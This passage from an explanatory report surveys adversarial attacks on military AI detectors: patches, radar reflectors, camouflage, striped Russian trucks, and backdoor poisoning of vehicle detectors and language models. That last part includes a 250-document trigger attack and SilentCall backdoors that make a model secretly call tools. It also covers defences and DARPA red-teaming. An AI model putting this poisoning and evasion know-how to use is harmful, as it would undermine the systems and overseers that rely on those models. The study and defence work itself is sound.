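Woo and Lee (2026) report similar tests on edited images in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They add mean average precision (mAP), a standard score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. Their paper also includes an outdoor test, but its frame counts and scores are identical to those of Du and colleagues, whom their results table cites, so it isn't independent confirmation. The table below covers the street scene,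 with mAP figures from Woo and Lee and confidence figures from Du and colleagues.

| Patch | Confidence lost, edited images | mAP, edited images | Confidence lost, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 56.2 | – |
| Computed, on the roof | 71% | 6.0 | 66–80% |
| Computed, around the car | 81% | 7.5 | 25–57% |
| Random, on the roof | 29% | 20.0 | Not tested |
| Random, around the car | 22% | 27.3 | Not tested |

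The strips around the car worked best in edited images but worst outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint disrupt a pattern on the ground, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

A random patch on the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 points by which mAP fell, although Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the computed patterns. In edited images of the car park, random patches reduced the detector's confidence by 51 percent. In outdoor tests there, computed patches reduced it by 25, 49 and 79 percent for the three cars. Without an outdoor test of random patches, nobody can tell how much of the real-world effect came from the computed patterns and how much from covering most of the roof.

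A patch can lower the detector's confidence without hiding the car. With a detection threshold of 0.5, a car that scored 0.9 is missed if its score falls by about 45 percent. The average drop was larger than that in nine of the eleven outdoor settings, which varied the car, the patch, the light and whether the car was moving. These are averages over many video frames, so the detector may still have found the car in some frames.

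Both papers conclude that simulating snow, rain and fog during the search doesn't make the patches more effective. Woo and Lee's figures are less clear. In every comparison, patches computed with simulated weather reduced confidence less but left a lower mAP. Smoothness mattered much more. When Woo and Lee removed the TV term from a search for patches around the car, the loss of confidence fell from 79 to 33 percent.

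Some researchers instead cover the whole vehicle in an adversarial pattern. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) evaluates such patterns in CARLA, a driving simulator, from 1,440 directions (eight elevations, at every two degrees around the car). But its real-world tests use 1:24 scale models of an Audi. These tests can show whether a pattern still works after printing and from different angles, but not whether it works on a full-size car seen through haze from hundreds of metres.

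An army is also unlikely to know its opponent's detector as well as these researchers knew theirs. Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patterns made for YOLOv2 transferred poorly to its successor, YOLOv3, and to a detector of a different design.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from the echoes of radar pulses sent out along a flight path. It works at night and through cloud and smoke. People find the images hard to read, so users depend more on software, and an attacker has less need to make a disguise look natural.

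*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack with corner reflectors. A corner reflector is three metal plates set at right angles, which send radar waves back towards their source and appear in the image as a bright spot. The researchers used MSTAR, a collection of US military radar images from the 1990s that shows ten kinds of vehicle, including T-72 tanks and ZIL-131 trucks, from all sides. Their main target, a neural network called AConvNet, classified 99.6 percent of the test images correctly.

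The simulated attacker could place four reflectors with 30-centimetre edges on or near the vehicle. Unlike in earlier studies, the attacker didn't know where the radar would be, so the program searched for positions and angles that raised the network's average loss over views from many directions. Each reflector is visible from only about a quarter of the directions around it, so the program pointed the four 90 degrees apart.

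The reflectors changed the network's classification in 69.1 percent of the images it had previously classified correctly. Reflectors at random positions, still 90 degrees apart, did so in only 7.4 percent, which shows that the bright spots alone had little effect. The outdoor car tests lack this comparison. Three well-placed reflectors changed 40.7 percent of the classifications, and eight changed 82.2 percent. The positions computed for AConvNet also worked against AlexNet in 76.9 percent of cases, although the attack transferred less well between most other pairs of networks.

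The attack succeeds if the network mistakes a T-72 for any of the other nine vehicles, most of which are also military, but the reflectors don't hide that something is there. The researchers also had to guess how bright a reflector would be compared with the vehicle, because MSTAR doesn't include absolute signal strength. They added the simulated echoes to the original image, which leaves out any reflections between the vehicle and the reflectors. The images of each vehicle type show one scene from different directions, so it is unknown whether the attack would work on another T-72 in another field.

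Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on a SAR system. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) did not physically demonstrate one either in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*. They designed their attack to match what electronic jamming could do to the radar signal, but they claim only "strong potential for physical realization".

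### Patterns, unfamiliar appearances and decoys

A vehicle can also escape a detector without any computed pattern, simply by looking unlike the training images. The cause is then distribution shift. If somebody changes the vehicle's appearance on purpose, this is still an evasion attack, but it doesn't depend on the details of one model. Training on images of the new appearance should repair much of the damage. An optimised pattern is harder to deal with, because an attacker who obtains the retrained model can compute another. (A patch can also serve as the trigger of a backdoor, but only if the attacker has poisoned the training data first.)

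Decoys, unlike disguises, are meant to be recognized as vehicles. An inflatable tank deceives a detector because it looks like the tanks in the training images, and it may deceive people for the same reason.

Optimised patterns can look like ordinary camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) divides a surface into angular cells, each containing the points nearest to one seed point, and colours them from a fixed military palette. The optimisation moves only the seed points. The resulting patterns resemble woodland, urban or desert camouflage but make several detectors measurably worse at detecting people. The method has not been shown to hide vehicles, but it means that a photograph of a camouflage pattern is not enough to tell whether the pattern was optimised.

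The best recent measurement of how unfamiliar appearance affects the detection of military vehicles comes from TNO. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained GroundingDINO, a modern detector, on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 303 web photographs of seven of these types under ordinary camouflage, which was not designed to defeat this detector. Mean average precision (mAP) still fell from 86.6 to 56.8.

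| Camouflage | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 86.6 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 |
| Netting | 60.4 |
| Branches and other foliage | 54.1 |

Most of these photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles generally remained easy to see, but similar types were hard to tell apart once foliage or nets covered their distinguishing parts. The figures therefore don't show how often a drone would overlook a camouflaged vehicle.

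Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, gives a more drastic example in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a robot's detection system on Marines walking, then challenged eight Marines to approach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight. Scharre's account is an anecdote from a DARPA official, without published test data. The Marines succeeded because the system had learned what walking people look like, and none of them looked like that. They did so without computing anything, and a human guard would have immediately noticed the pair giggling under the box.

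### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian military trucks painted in black and white zebra stripes. Ukraine was then stepping up drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a cheap American drone that uses AI to help find targets. According to Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*, the stripes covered even the wheels and tyres on some trucks. They resemble the dazzle paint used on ships in the First World War, but that was meant to mislead people. Submarine commanders could still see a painted ship, but found it harder to judge its speed and course.

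Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes' effect depends on a detector's training data. A detector might associate Russian trucks with features such as forest green and the letter Z. The stripes would "certainly have an effect" on the detector, he said, if its training images did not include them. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise said that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution". He thought the tactic might work better than many people realise, but only for a short time.

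Both are describing distribution shift. Neither suggests that anyone computed the stripes against a Ukrainian detector, and nothing in the press reports indicates it.

A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no details. The spokesperson also said that a human authorises every strike. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose the object to attack, which software may have flagged, so the Ukrainian military site Defence Express, quoted by Vesti.bg in *Тактика от 100 години*, expects the paint to make little difference. An operator using a thermal camera might not see the stripes.

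In 2023, images of Russian aircraft with car tyres on their wings puzzled observers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered an explanation in 2024, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top of its wings. This would matter most for a long-range missile that selects an aircraft on the ground without an operator. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases as ordinary decoys, intended to draw missiles towards empty concrete.

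All of this is expert opinion and observation. No published test measures how often a detector misses a striped truck or an aircraft covered in tyres, and no public data show whether such vehicles survive longer. Moore's remark suggests that US forces had seen the effect in their own models, but she gave no figures. The TNO results make it plausible that such disguises affect the Ukrainian detectors, but they can't show how large the effect is, because branches and nets hide a truck's outline and stripes don't.

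### Counter-measures and delays

The obvious response to a new appearance is to retrain the detector. Humphreys expects a cycle in which Ukraine retrains its detector on thousands of images of striped vehicles, Russia changes the pattern, and Ukraine has to start again. RFE/RL had already seen a truck with black and white swirls instead of stripes.

Stein and colleagues show how a defender might adapt to camouflage more quickly. They used Qwen, an image-editing model, to add camouflage to vehicles in their photographs, so they needed no real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. They then retrained the detector on a mixture of one quarter edited and three quarters original images. Its mAP on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss caused by camouflage, and its performance on uncamouflaged vehicles hardly changed. Drawing black bars across the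 photographs instead raised mAP to 62.6, so some of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

Qwen produced convincing branches and nets from a written description but failed with multi-spectral camouflage, which was probably rare in its training data. Retraining the detector on those failed images lowered mAP for that type from 75.4 to 70.9. After the researchers adapted Qwen with 14 real examples, mAP rose to between 76.5 and 79.8, depending on the share of edited images. Zebra stripes should be easy for an image-editing model to add, so a new paint scheme may give Russia less time than Humphreys' "thousands of images" implies.

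Ukraine would still have to notice the new pattern, check the retrained detector and load it onto its drones. Russia has to repaint every truck it wants to protect and can't see the detector's scores. It can only watch whether drones hit fewer striped trucks than green ones, and the difference might have other causes. To optimise a pattern, Russia would also need Ukraine's model or a good surrogate, perhaps from a captured drone. Neither side has published how long its part of the cycle takes.

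A developer could instead train a detector in advance to accept a wider range of appearances. De Cubber warns against widening the range too far, because a detector trained on military buses should not classify school buses as military.

A second sensor can defeat a disguise made for the first. Business Standard cites analysts at The War Zone, a military news site, who say that paint may hardly affect thermal cameras. To fool those too, the disguise would also have to change the vehicle's heat pattern, as multi-spectral camouflage is designed to do. A roof patch printed on paper would not disturb a radar image, and corner reflectors around a tank would do little to hide it from an ordinary camera. But a second sensor adds weight and expense to a drone that sells for about 6,000 dollars.

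Tracking a vehicle over time gives the detector more chances to detect it. If a patch hides a car in 90 percent of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance of missing the car in all 25 frames of a one-second video is only 7 percent. But successive frames show the same patch from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so the real chance of missing it is higher. Woo and Lee recommend checking whether detections are consistent from frame to frame, but did not test this. They also cite a 2024 attack in which printed patches disrupted both tracking and detection.

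People are good at noticing these disguises. In AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute recommends keeping humans involved because they can recognise an attack and correct the system. The zebra stripes may even make a truck easier for people to spot against open country. A reviewer who sees only the objects that software has flagged can reject a painted aircraft or a school bus, but won't see a truck that the detector missed. Somebody has to watch the video itself to catch that truck, which is harder when one operator supervises several drones.

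## Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

A disguise works only if it exploits a weakness the detector already has. An attacker who can alter the training data can plant a backdoor, which is a new weakness set off by a trigger the attacker chooses in advance. Unlike poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, a backdoor leaves the detector behaving normally until the trigger appears.

### How a backdoor works

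Gu and colleagues described the basic method in 2017. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured square, to some of the training images and changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. A model trained on these images learns to associate the trigger with that class.

The toy malware detector shows why ordinary accuracy survives. Give it a third feature, x₃, which is 1 if a file contains a certain unusual string of text and 0 if it doesn't. None of the four original programs contains the string. The attacker plants a copy of the malicious program at (6, 2) that does contain it, with the label "harmless". Training now gives

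f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)/4 − 2x₃,

which fits all five examples exactly. Files without the string get the same scores as before, so no test on clean files can reveal the change. The author's malware at (6, 3) still scores +0.75 without the string, but it scores −1.25 with it.

One planted example is enough here, however many clean files the developer collects, because no clean file contains the string, so none affects its weight. If the detector can't measure x₃, however, the planted program has the same features as a genuine one but the opposite label. If a share p of the malicious training programs have false labels, spread evenly, the average score of malicious programs drops from 1 to 1 − 2p. The damage then depends on p, and it affects files without the string too.

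Changing labels in this way is called a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, every planted example keeps its correct label. Suppose the attacker submits a harmless clean-up tool at (5, 4) that contains the string. The original rule wrongly scores it +0.25, and the antivirus company correctly labels it harmless. Training corrects the error by giving the string a weight of −1.25, so the malware at (6, 3) scores −0.5 once its author adds the string. A tool at (2, 6) would not help the attacker, because the detector already scores it correctly and training would leave the string's weight unchanged.

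*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi and Meyer, 2020) applies clean-label poisoning to malware classifiers. Developers often get training files from crowdsourced feeds, to which outsiders can contribute. The researchers chose the features and values that make up the trigger using explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's answers. They report effective attacks on classifiers of Windows programs, PDFs and Android apps, and they wrote a tool that adds the trigger to a Windows program without breaking it. The attack was hardest to defend against when the planted files resembled ordinary harmless ones.

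### Backdoors in object detectors

An object detector can report several objects in one image, so a trigger can do more than change a single label. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted four kinds of backdoor in YOLOv3 and another detector, Faster R-CNN. They used two public collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO, with "person" as the target class. The table shows the attack success rates for YOLOv3.

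| What the trigger should do | Images poisoned | Success on VOC | Success on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the detector report a person who isn't there | 10% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Turn one object into a "person" | 30% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Turn every object in the image into a "person" | 30% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Hide a person | 20% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

Making the detector report a person who wasn't there was easiest, because the detector only has to recognise the trigger. Hiding or relabelling an object is harder, because the trigger has to override what the detector has learned about that object's appearance. Relabelling everything in the image is usually harder still, because a single patch in the corner has to affect objects elsewhere.

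These rates can overstate the attacker's success, because a detector may draw two boxes round the same object, one with the false label and one with the true label. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack that relabels one object on COCO with three detectors. Each detector reported the false class for more than 99 percent of the objects with a trigger, but it also reported the true class for 45 to 76 percent of them. In photographs of real traffic signs with a physical trigger, Faster R-CNN reported the false class 94 percent of the time and the true class 99 percent of the time. An operator who sees conflicting labels on one object has a reason to look more closely.

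### The TNO experiment

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) of TNO tried a backdoor attack on detectors of military vehicles. They found no large public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images from public sources online. The images show 2,438 vehicles, classed as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained versions of YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10 on these images.

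They adapted Chan and colleagues' attack that relabels every object in an image. The trigger was a colourful square patch in the top-left corner, and its presence was supposed to make the detector call every vehicle a military truck. The images measured 320 by 320 pixels, and the patch ranged from 10 to 50 pixels across. The researchers made it slightly transparent by replacing each pixel underneath with

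0.8 × patch + 0.2 × original image.

They then labelled all the vehicles in the poisoned images as trucks. To measure attack success, they put the patch on every test image and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a truck. They also calculated the detector's F1 score on clean images. This score combines the share of the detector's answers that are correct with the share of objects it identifies, and a perfect score is 100. The ranges in the table cover nine patch sizes.

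| Detector | Images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5% |

With 30 percent of the images poisoned, the attack on YOLOv3 succeeded at most 28.9 percent of the time, far below Chan and colleagues' results on VOC and COCO. Its success rate reached 52.2 percent with 40 percent of the images poisoned and the largest patch, but F1 on clean images fell from 94.2 to 71.5. A developer who tested that detector on correctly labelled images would know something was wrong. Poisoning 20 percent of the images lowered YOLOv10's F1 score less, but the attack succeeded no more than 10 percent of the time.

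### How much did the patch do?

Even the modest success rates may have little to do with the patch. The poisoned detectors also mistook many vehicles for trucks in clean images, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with the patch. Suppose a detector mistakes 25 of 100 tanks for trucks when the patch is present and 25 of 100 when it is absent. The attack success rate is 25 percent, but the patch has had no effect.

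The false labels alone could produce this result. With 30 or 40 percent of the training images poisoned, the detector was trained on many tanks and cars labelled as trucks. If it failed to link those labels to a small square in the corner, it would learn to classify tanks and cars as trucks some of the time, as the toy detector does when it can't measure x₃.

Patch size had no consistent effect, which supports the same conclusion. At 30 percent poisoning, the attack on YOLOv10 worked best with the smallest patch, which covers only a thousandth of the image. It succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, and no other size exceeded 24 percent. The detector trained with that patch also had the lowest F1 on clean images of any YOLOv10 at that poisoning rate. At 40 percent poisoning, the patch size with the highest F1 had the lowest attack success for both detectors. An attack that works best when the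 detector is generally worse looks more like mislabelling than a backdoor. The 52.2 percent result doesn't fit this pattern, because its F1 was higher than for most other patch sizes.

Liezenga and colleagues also suspect the false labels more than the patch, though they still consider patch attacks a possible threat. Training another detector on the same false labels without the patch would help separate the two effects.

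The dataset limits what the experiment can show about military systems. It's small, has only three classes, and consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground in which the vehicles are fairly large. Pictures taken from drones would be more useful for many military purposes. The researchers tested the attack with one patch design, which they inserted digitally, so the experiment doesn't show whether a printed patch on a tank would have the same effect.

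Evidence from traffic signs suggests that a physical trigger is weaker than a digital one but can still work. A stronger attack developed by Dunnett and colleagues hid 93 to 98 percent of signs with a digital trigger in a fixed position, depending on the detector, but only 60 to 85 percent in photographs of signs with a physical trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) also treats it as important that an attack can activate a backdoor from several fields of view. This matters for military vehicles because an attacker can't choose the angle from which a drone will photograph them.

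### Finding the patch before training

The TNO team also looked for a way to remove poisoned images before training. Their method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs tends to rebuild ordinary scenes well and strange patches badly.

AutoDetect compares each pixel with its rebuilt version. It averages the errors within a 25-by-25-pixel square, which the researchers call a slice, and moves the square across the image one pixel at a time. It flags the whole image if the worst slice has a higher average error than, for example, 95 percent of those from clean images. Checking the worst slice gives AutoDetect a better chance of finding a small patch than averaging over the entire image, where hundreds of ordinary slices would hide one bad slice.

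The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5. On the military images, AutoDetect scored 0.941, and the best of the other methods tested, a patch-finding method called PAD, scored 0.902. The gap was much wider on COCO, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and PAD scored 0.633. Another strong method, TRACE, has a published score of 0.924 on COCO, but the TNO team didn't run it on the military images.

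These scores are for patches 25 pixels across, the same size as the slices. Smaller patches are harder to find. If the average error is 0.5 on a patch and 0.1 elsewhere, a 25-pixel patch gives its slice an error of 0.5, but a 10-pixel patch fills only 16 percent of the slice and raises its error to just 0.164. On COCO, AutoDetect scored 0.503 on 10-pixel patches, which is no better than guessing. Even with 10-pixel slices, it scored only 0.632.

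In attack tests by Liezenga and colleagues with 30 percent poison, the most successful patches were 10 pixels across for YOLOv10 and 15 for YOLOv3. Yet the researchers question whether such small patches can poison a detector effectively enough to matter. They can dismiss small patches only if the false labels caused those results, and then the tests can't show that larger patches work either.

Of the three patches in the detection tests, AutoDetect found a high-contrast chessboard most easily and a picture of a banana least easily. Other researchers have used a particular T-shirt or a basketball as a trigger, and *CIS-BA* (2025) describes earlier work in which rotating an object to a certain angle activated the backdoor. AutoDetect looks for visual oddities, so there is no obvious reason it would flag a rotated truck.

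The tests of AutoDetect contained as many poisoned images as clean ones, but real poison may be rare. With a threshold of 95 percent, AutoDetect classified 95 percent of VOC images correctly. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean images, a developer with a million images would have to inspect about 50,000 false alarms to find a few hundred poisoned images. AutoDetect also needs some clean images from the user's field to set the normal range of errors, but 99 were enough for the military data, which is few enough to check by hand.

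### When 250 documents are enough

Large language models learn from billions of words of text, so poisoning a fixed share of that text would require an enormous number of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

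They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred randomly chosen tokens (words or parts of words). They aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

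The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed.

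Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated backdoor might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor that made the model switch languages. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards.

Some image classifiers can also be poisoned with very little data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied datasets such as LAION-400M, which lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images but doesn't contain the images, so each developer downloads them separately. When a web domain's registration expires, anyone can buy the domain and put different images at the listed addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads something different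 from what the dataset's creators saw.

They calculated that an attacker could control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for 60 dollars a year. The attacker can't change the captions, so he has to find entries with suitable captions and replace their images. In a simulation on their own copy of the data, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and got a model to misclassify one chosen picture in 60 percent of cases. This targeted poisoning affected only the chosen picture, whereas a backdoor would work on any picture with the trigger. It still shows that an outsider can get enough images into a public dataset to poison a model.

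Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

### Number and share

The TNO team had to poison 30 or 40 percent of the images for even a doubtful effect, while poisoning 0.00016 percent of the text was enough for a language model. The gap is much smaller in absolute numbers. Twenty percent of 1,456 images is at most 291, and 40 percent is at most 582. The poisoned share in the TNO tests was so large partly because the dataset was small.

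The number of planted examples matters because a model needs enough of them to learn the trigger. Adding clean examples does little to prevent that learning, because they don't contain the trigger. The planted examples' share of the training data matters when they also affect how the model handles ordinary inputs. Hundreds of tanks labelled "truck" would hardly affect a detector trained on a million correctly labelled vehicles, but among 1,456 images they change what the detector learns about tanks.

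*SilentCall* (2026) planted backdoors that make a language model secretly call software tools, and varied the number of poisoned examples separately from their share of the training data. In 161 training runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. From about 1,000 examples, backdoors commonly took hold. An attacker also needs enough clean data to conceal the backdoor, because clean examples teach the model to behave normally without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

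The TNO results could fit this account. The dataset may have had too few triggered images to teach the detector the backdoor, but enough false labels to make the poisoning noticeable. If so, a larger military dataset might be easier to poison unnoticed, because a few thousand planted images would be a small share of it. But nobody has shown that the thresholds for language models apply to object detectors.

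Some results from object detectors suggest that an attack's success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned images. With 30 percent of the images poisoned, Chan and colleagues' attack that relabels every object was less successful on COCO than on VOC, even though COCO is much larger and so had many more poisoned images. They also hid 37 percent of sheep by poisoning only 1 percent of VOC images, whereas an unpoisoned detector missed fewer than 5 percent when the trigger was present. The amount of poisoning required evidently depends on the images and on what the backdoor has to do.

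### Routes into military training data

A military developer could get poisoned data from a public dataset. Liezenga and colleagues write that building a military detector without open datasets or pretrained models takes a very long time and is sometimes impossible. They assume that nobody will inspect every image in a large public collection, so even a conspicuous patch could go unnoticed.

An attacker could also supply a poisoned pretrained model. The developer may train it further on carefully checked images, but this doesn't always remove the backdoor. Chan and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on poisoned COCO images and then on clean VOC images. The trigger still made the detector report nonexistent people in 92 percent of attempts and miss real people in 51 percent. It made the detector label every object a "person" in only 14.5 percent. The attack that TNO chose may therefore be a poor guide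 to which backdoors can survive in a downloaded model.

Whoever trains a model can also plant a stronger backdoor than someone who controls only the data. Dunnett and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for each box in which the detector correctly recognised an object with a trigger:

−log[1 − σ(z − τ)].

Here z is the detector's raw score for the true class, τ is a threshold, and σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.007 when z is five below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5 when z is five above it. Training can keep the penalty low only by stopping the detector from recognising the object.

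With this penalty, the trigger hid 97 to 98 percent of objects in COCO images from three detectors. Attacks that changed only the data hid 29 to 62 percent from two of the detectors, though the best of them did as well as the new attack on the third. In most tests with traffic signs, the trigger still hid more than 40 percent of signs after further training on 50 or 100 clean images. But both studies used clean images of classes the model already knew, so they don't show whether a backdoor would carry over to a new class, such as "tank", that a military developer adds.

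Images collected in the field offer a third route. An opponent who expects to be photographed could put patches on vehicles or buildings, as Liezenga and colleagues point out. The opponent wouldn't control the labels, so this would have to be a clean-label attack. For example, an army might paint a distinctive mark only on its trucks. Enemy analysts would correctly label the vehicles as trucks, and their detector might learn to associate the mark with trucks. The army could then paint the mark on its tanks to try to make the detector classify them as trucks.

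This would be difficult in practice. If the detector can already recognise the trucks by their shape, learning the mark would do little to reduce its errors in training, as with the toy detector when the harmless tool is at (2, 6). The army would also have to wait for its opponent to collect the images and retrain the detector. The TNO team did not test a clean-label attack, but they warn that a subtle version, which has worked against image classifiers, could be much more dangerous than their own attack if someone adapted it to object detectors.

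### Checking where the data came from

In May 2025, US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued joint guidance on these risks. The guidance, NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025), covers every stage of an AI system's life, from planning to operation. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems, among others, to review the guidance.

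Much of the advice concerns provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. The agencies recommend a signed log that users can add to but not delete from, and they want whoever makes a change to sign it digitally. If a source later turns out to be compromised, the developer can use the log to find its images, remove them and retrain, though the log doesn't show whether an image is poisoned.

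The agencies recommend cryptographic hashes to protect against expired domains. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The dataset's creators publish a hash for each image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. This stops an attacker from replacing the image later, but it can't detect an image that was poisoned before its hash was computed.

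Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good data, because websites often resize or re-encode images, which changes the hash even though the picture looks the same. Carlini and colleagues found that some 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed measurably within about five months. The researchers recommended integrity checks to the maintainers of ten datasets, who adopted them for six, but three large datasets published after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

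The NSA, CISA and FBI advise buyers of pretrained models to consider requiring formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. A supplier that missed a backdoor could still honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only known compromises. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't check properly until some system for establishing trust is available.

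The agencies' suggestion to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison is less convincing for backdoors. They say it works only if there are few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor even when clean text vastly outnumbered them. In *SilentCall*, the clean data helped keep the backdoor hidden. More clean data should help against false labels that damage ordinary performance, as in the TNO tests.

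The agencies also recommend monitoring a system's performance. They suggest that a sudden change is more likely to mean an attack, while a gradual change is more likely to mean distribution shift. However, a successful backdoor does not change performance until somebody uses the trigger.

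## Testing military AI against attack

The published experiments on disguised vehicles and poisoned detectors used research models, mostly under conditions the researchers controlled. Finding out how much the results matter in the field requires attacking real military systems. The Pentagon agency DARPA began funding Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019 to find better defences. In 2025 it announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is building a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

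### GARD

DARPA started the GARD programme because existing defences protected models only against specific attacks that their designers had anticipated. It wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack, and planned to test them in realistic scenarios (DARPA, *GARD*, 2019).

In 2021 the researchers released their testing tools to the public. Armory is a software testbed that runs a defence against known attacks and lets the user vary the scenario. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers test physical patches against object detectors. Google contributed a set of defences already known to be broken, so researchers could practise finding the faults. DARPA (2021) explained that developers often expected a defence to stop many attacks, then found that even minor variations defeated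 it.

DARPA's GARD program wound down in fiscal 2024. That March, Matt Turek, a deputy office director at the agency, said it had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of them. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes no test results to support his claim about the defenses. State-of-the-art defenses can also fail often, since the best CIFAR-10 network of 2024 still misclassified a quarter of attacked photographs.

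The testing tools may prove more useful than the defences. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes an extended version of the toolbox that IBM built with the Pentagon's AI office for military uses such as drones and surveillance.

### What nobody had demonstrated

DARPA's *SABER* states that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA concludes that the risks are largely unknown. It also says that the Pentagon has little ability to check deployed systems for such weaknesses, so the lack of demonstrations is weak evidence that the attacks would fail.

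The statement is also consistent with the outdoor tests on cars, because the researchers chose the site, the camera position and the detector. Russia is using striped trucks in a real war, but their effect is unknown. Other armies may have run tests in secret. DARPA also had a reason to stress the gap, since it had a programme to justify, but the published research gives no reason to doubt that the gap exists.

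DARPA's 2025 call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives two reasons why laboratory results may mislead. Most studies give the attacker the model's weights or direct control of its input without explaining how an enemy would get either. They also tend to use single images instead of the changing views of a moving sensor.

DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice. This is reasonable for any one attack, because a patch that works on edited images will rarely work better on a muddy truck. But an enemy could exceed those rates by combining methods that researchers have tested separately. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told bidders in a 2025 presentation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that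 no earlier work had combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with adversarial machine learning.

### The ground vehicle and the drone

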